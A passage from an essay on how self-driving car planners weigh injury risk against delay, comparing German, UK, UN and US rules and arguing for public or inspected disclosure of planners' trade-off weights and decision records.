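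The argument is strong when the cars are known to be safer and a stricter standard would keep them all off the road. Often a narrower remedy is available. When Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, the Austin school district asked the company to suspend driving only during pick-up and drop-off times. If that had removed 10,000 miles of driving a day, it would have led to roughly one extra injury crash every 32 days, which seems acceptable to protect children from a known fault. Removing the whole fleet would have been much harder to justify.

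A more radical version of the argument is that cars should be allowed while they are still more dangerous than human drivers, because early use will make them safer sooner. In their earlier draft, Menon and Alexander note that accepting a higher short-term risk isn't current good practice and needs its own justification. The people who bear the early risk may not be the ones who benefit.

### What the law requires companies to show

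Germany has an unusually explicit rule about objectives. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021, requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The section has no rule about the number of people endangered, so it leaves open whether a car may steer towards one person to spare two.

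The manufacturer must describe the system and make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets these requirements. Checking the objective is therefore up to the authority, but the Act doesn't require the manufacturer to publish its formula or weights. An outsider could hardly check compliance by watching the cars, because choices between lives are so rare.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them (a positive risk balance). In 2025 the government said it expected the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

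British law already judges human drivers in similar terms. A person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, which can happen even within the speed limit. This standard covers how fast a car should approach a school, which Waymo's Santa Monica comparison left out. It gives less guidance on how to divide risk between a cyclist and an oncoming driver, since careful people might do this differently. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 2022 that the rules should also avoid moving risk onto vulnerable groups.

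The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information that the regulator requires. Officials could therefore obtain a planner's objective if they asked for it, but the company has no general duty to publish it.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The manufacturer must present a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling risk throughout the product's life (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). An outside body must audit those procedures (Alvarez, *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The January 2026 draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving,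 *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, one version should take effect in January 2027, after which a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that treaty. The other version has no force in a country until that country makes its own rules, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out.

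A safety case lets an authority ask how a planner weighs a cyclist's risk against a delay. But the draft rules emphasised the argument as a whole and set no single numerical threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must support the case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and report on safety after release, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. These are mostly tests of behaviour, so a manufacturer could probably use them to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable without stating the planner's weights, unless the authority insisted. The official guidance on interpreting the rules, due later in 2026, could change this.

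In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no regulator has to approve a design before release, so federal crash reporting matters more. Companies must report where and when a qualifying crash happened, who was hurt and what the vehicles were doing. They don't have to report the mileage needed to calculate crash rates or how the planner weighs outcomes. They can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential.

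NHTSA can demand much more once it suspects a defect. Waymo's recall report is one of the clearest public accounts of a commercial planner's priorities, but the company filed it only after its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

### Letting society write the goal

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that governments should specify the objective themselves. Their starting point is that obeying every traffic rule isn't always safest. Human drivers use discretion, and the police seldom notice or prosecute small infringements. An automated car records every infringement, and its engineers have to decide in advance which ones it may commit.

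The Law Commission consulted the public on, among other things, whether autonomous vehicles should ever be allowed to speed, and received 178 responses. Some respondents would never allow it, arguing that any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it for at most five or ten seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives.

Suppose a car travelling at 27 metres per second (60 mph) is overtaking a lorry travelling at 22, and must gain another 25 metres before it can pull in. This will take five seconds. At 30 metres per second it would take about three, ignoring the time spent accelerating, but the car would have 23 per cent more kinetic energy in any collision. Opponents replied that the car should drop back, or should never have begun to overtake. That is often right, and it suggests that the planner should compare the risks before the car pulls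 out.

The other case was mounting the pavement, which English law forbids except to save life. Most respondents would let an automated car do it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would forbid it altogether because children and disabled people might not be able to get out of the way.

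Reed and colleagues conclude that no list of exceptions could cover every situation. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions by what society values. An international body would design the framework, and each country's government would set the values after public consultation and revise them as evidence came in. Manufacturers could still choose how sporty or comfortable a car feels, as long as the car complied with the function. They reject letting owners choose between selfish and altruistic settings, because a selfish choice could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

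The function could take account of more than outcomes, for example by treating driving towards someone on the pavement as worse than exposing a motorist to the same risk. The researchers also worry about applying it only in emergencies, because nobody can define an emergency precisely enough for software. This fits the earlier point that ordinary choices of gap and speed distribute most of the risk.

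The proposal would help anyone checking a car because the standard would be public. At present, an inspector who finds that a car's planner accepts ten seconds of delay to avoid a given risk has no official figure to compare that with. The proposal would supply one, and an elected minister would answer for it.

Choosing the number is the hard part, and Reed and colleagues say little about how to do it. They report that everyone who voted in a poll at a European conference agreed that automated driving should put safety ahead of comfort and travel time. Applied literally, that rule would keep the car parked, since every trip carries some risk. A usable function needs a limit on how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and Dutch students in an experiment by Gros and colleagues disagreed widely over simpler questions. A majority of drivers might also vote for weights that endanger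 cyclists, so the function would need to include a minimum level of protection for each group.

Two cars that use the same function with the same weights will still act differently if one underestimates how often pedestrians step off the kerb. Reed and colleagues suggest that after a collision a manufacturer could use the function to demonstrate that its car acted safely and ethically. The manufacturer could do so only if the car had also recorded the estimates it fed into the function.

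### Records of decisions

Speed, position and braking reveal what a car did but not why. The earlier example of a car passing a cyclist shows what else an investigator needs. The planner minimises w × risk + delay, and an acceptable w of 1 would make it choose the medium pass. Suppose it passed close and hit her. The record might contain either of these sets of figures:

| | Weight (w) | Estimated risk of passing close | Score: wide | Score: medium | Score: close |
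|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 0.2 | 9 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Wrong estimate | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The planner picks the close pass in both cases. In the first, its objective gives her safety too little weight, and in the second, its estimate of the danger is wrong.

A useful decision record would include what the car detected, where it expected each person to go and how certain it was. It would also list the main alternatives with their scores on each part of the formula, the weights in use and the software version. It would need the raw sensor data as well, because if the car failed to detect a cyclist, the rest of the record would not show that one was there.

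Investigators would need records of ordinary drives as well as crashes. If a fleet's planners estimated a one in 100,000 chance of a collision on each of ten million passes, there should have been about 100 collisions. If there were 400, the estimates were too low by a factor of four, even if each decision looked sensible. A company could keep the inputs and the exact software and rerun any decision on request, which would take far less space than storing every candidate path. This would also work for an end-to-end network, which has no separate scores to record, because an inspector could rerun it while changing one input at a time.

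The new UN rules require data recorders and monitoring after release. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* describes this as giving public bodies unprecedented access to data, but the data may not explain why a vehicle acted as it did. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to extract and interpret a vehicle's records, and that some of the information may be proprietary.

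Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. Competitors could copy software that cost billions to develop, and people who know how a model works can design stronger attacks on it. Sensor recordings show passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. A published weight can also look callous, since any number that compares injuries with delay implies that some injuries are worth risking to save time. A company that disclosed a sensible weight might therefore suffer for it, while a rival whose network had a worse one could avoid criticism by disclosing nothing.

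These are strong reasons to keep source code and raw recordings secret, but much weaker reasons to keep the trade-offs secret, because the trade-offs are easy to state and would give a competitor little help in building a car. The fear of looking callous is an argument for making every company disclose its trade-offs, so that none is punished for disclosing first.

Confidential inspection would deal with most of the remaining concerns. For security audits, Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend giving a trustworthy, independent third party full access to the model under confidentiality, and the same arrangement could be used to check objectives. The public would then have to trust the inspector, which is difficult if the company chooses and pays the inspector and can redact the report, as Cruise did with Exponent's. An inspector appointed by a regulator could keep the code secret and still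 publish how many seconds a car will wait to give a cyclist another half metre of clearance.
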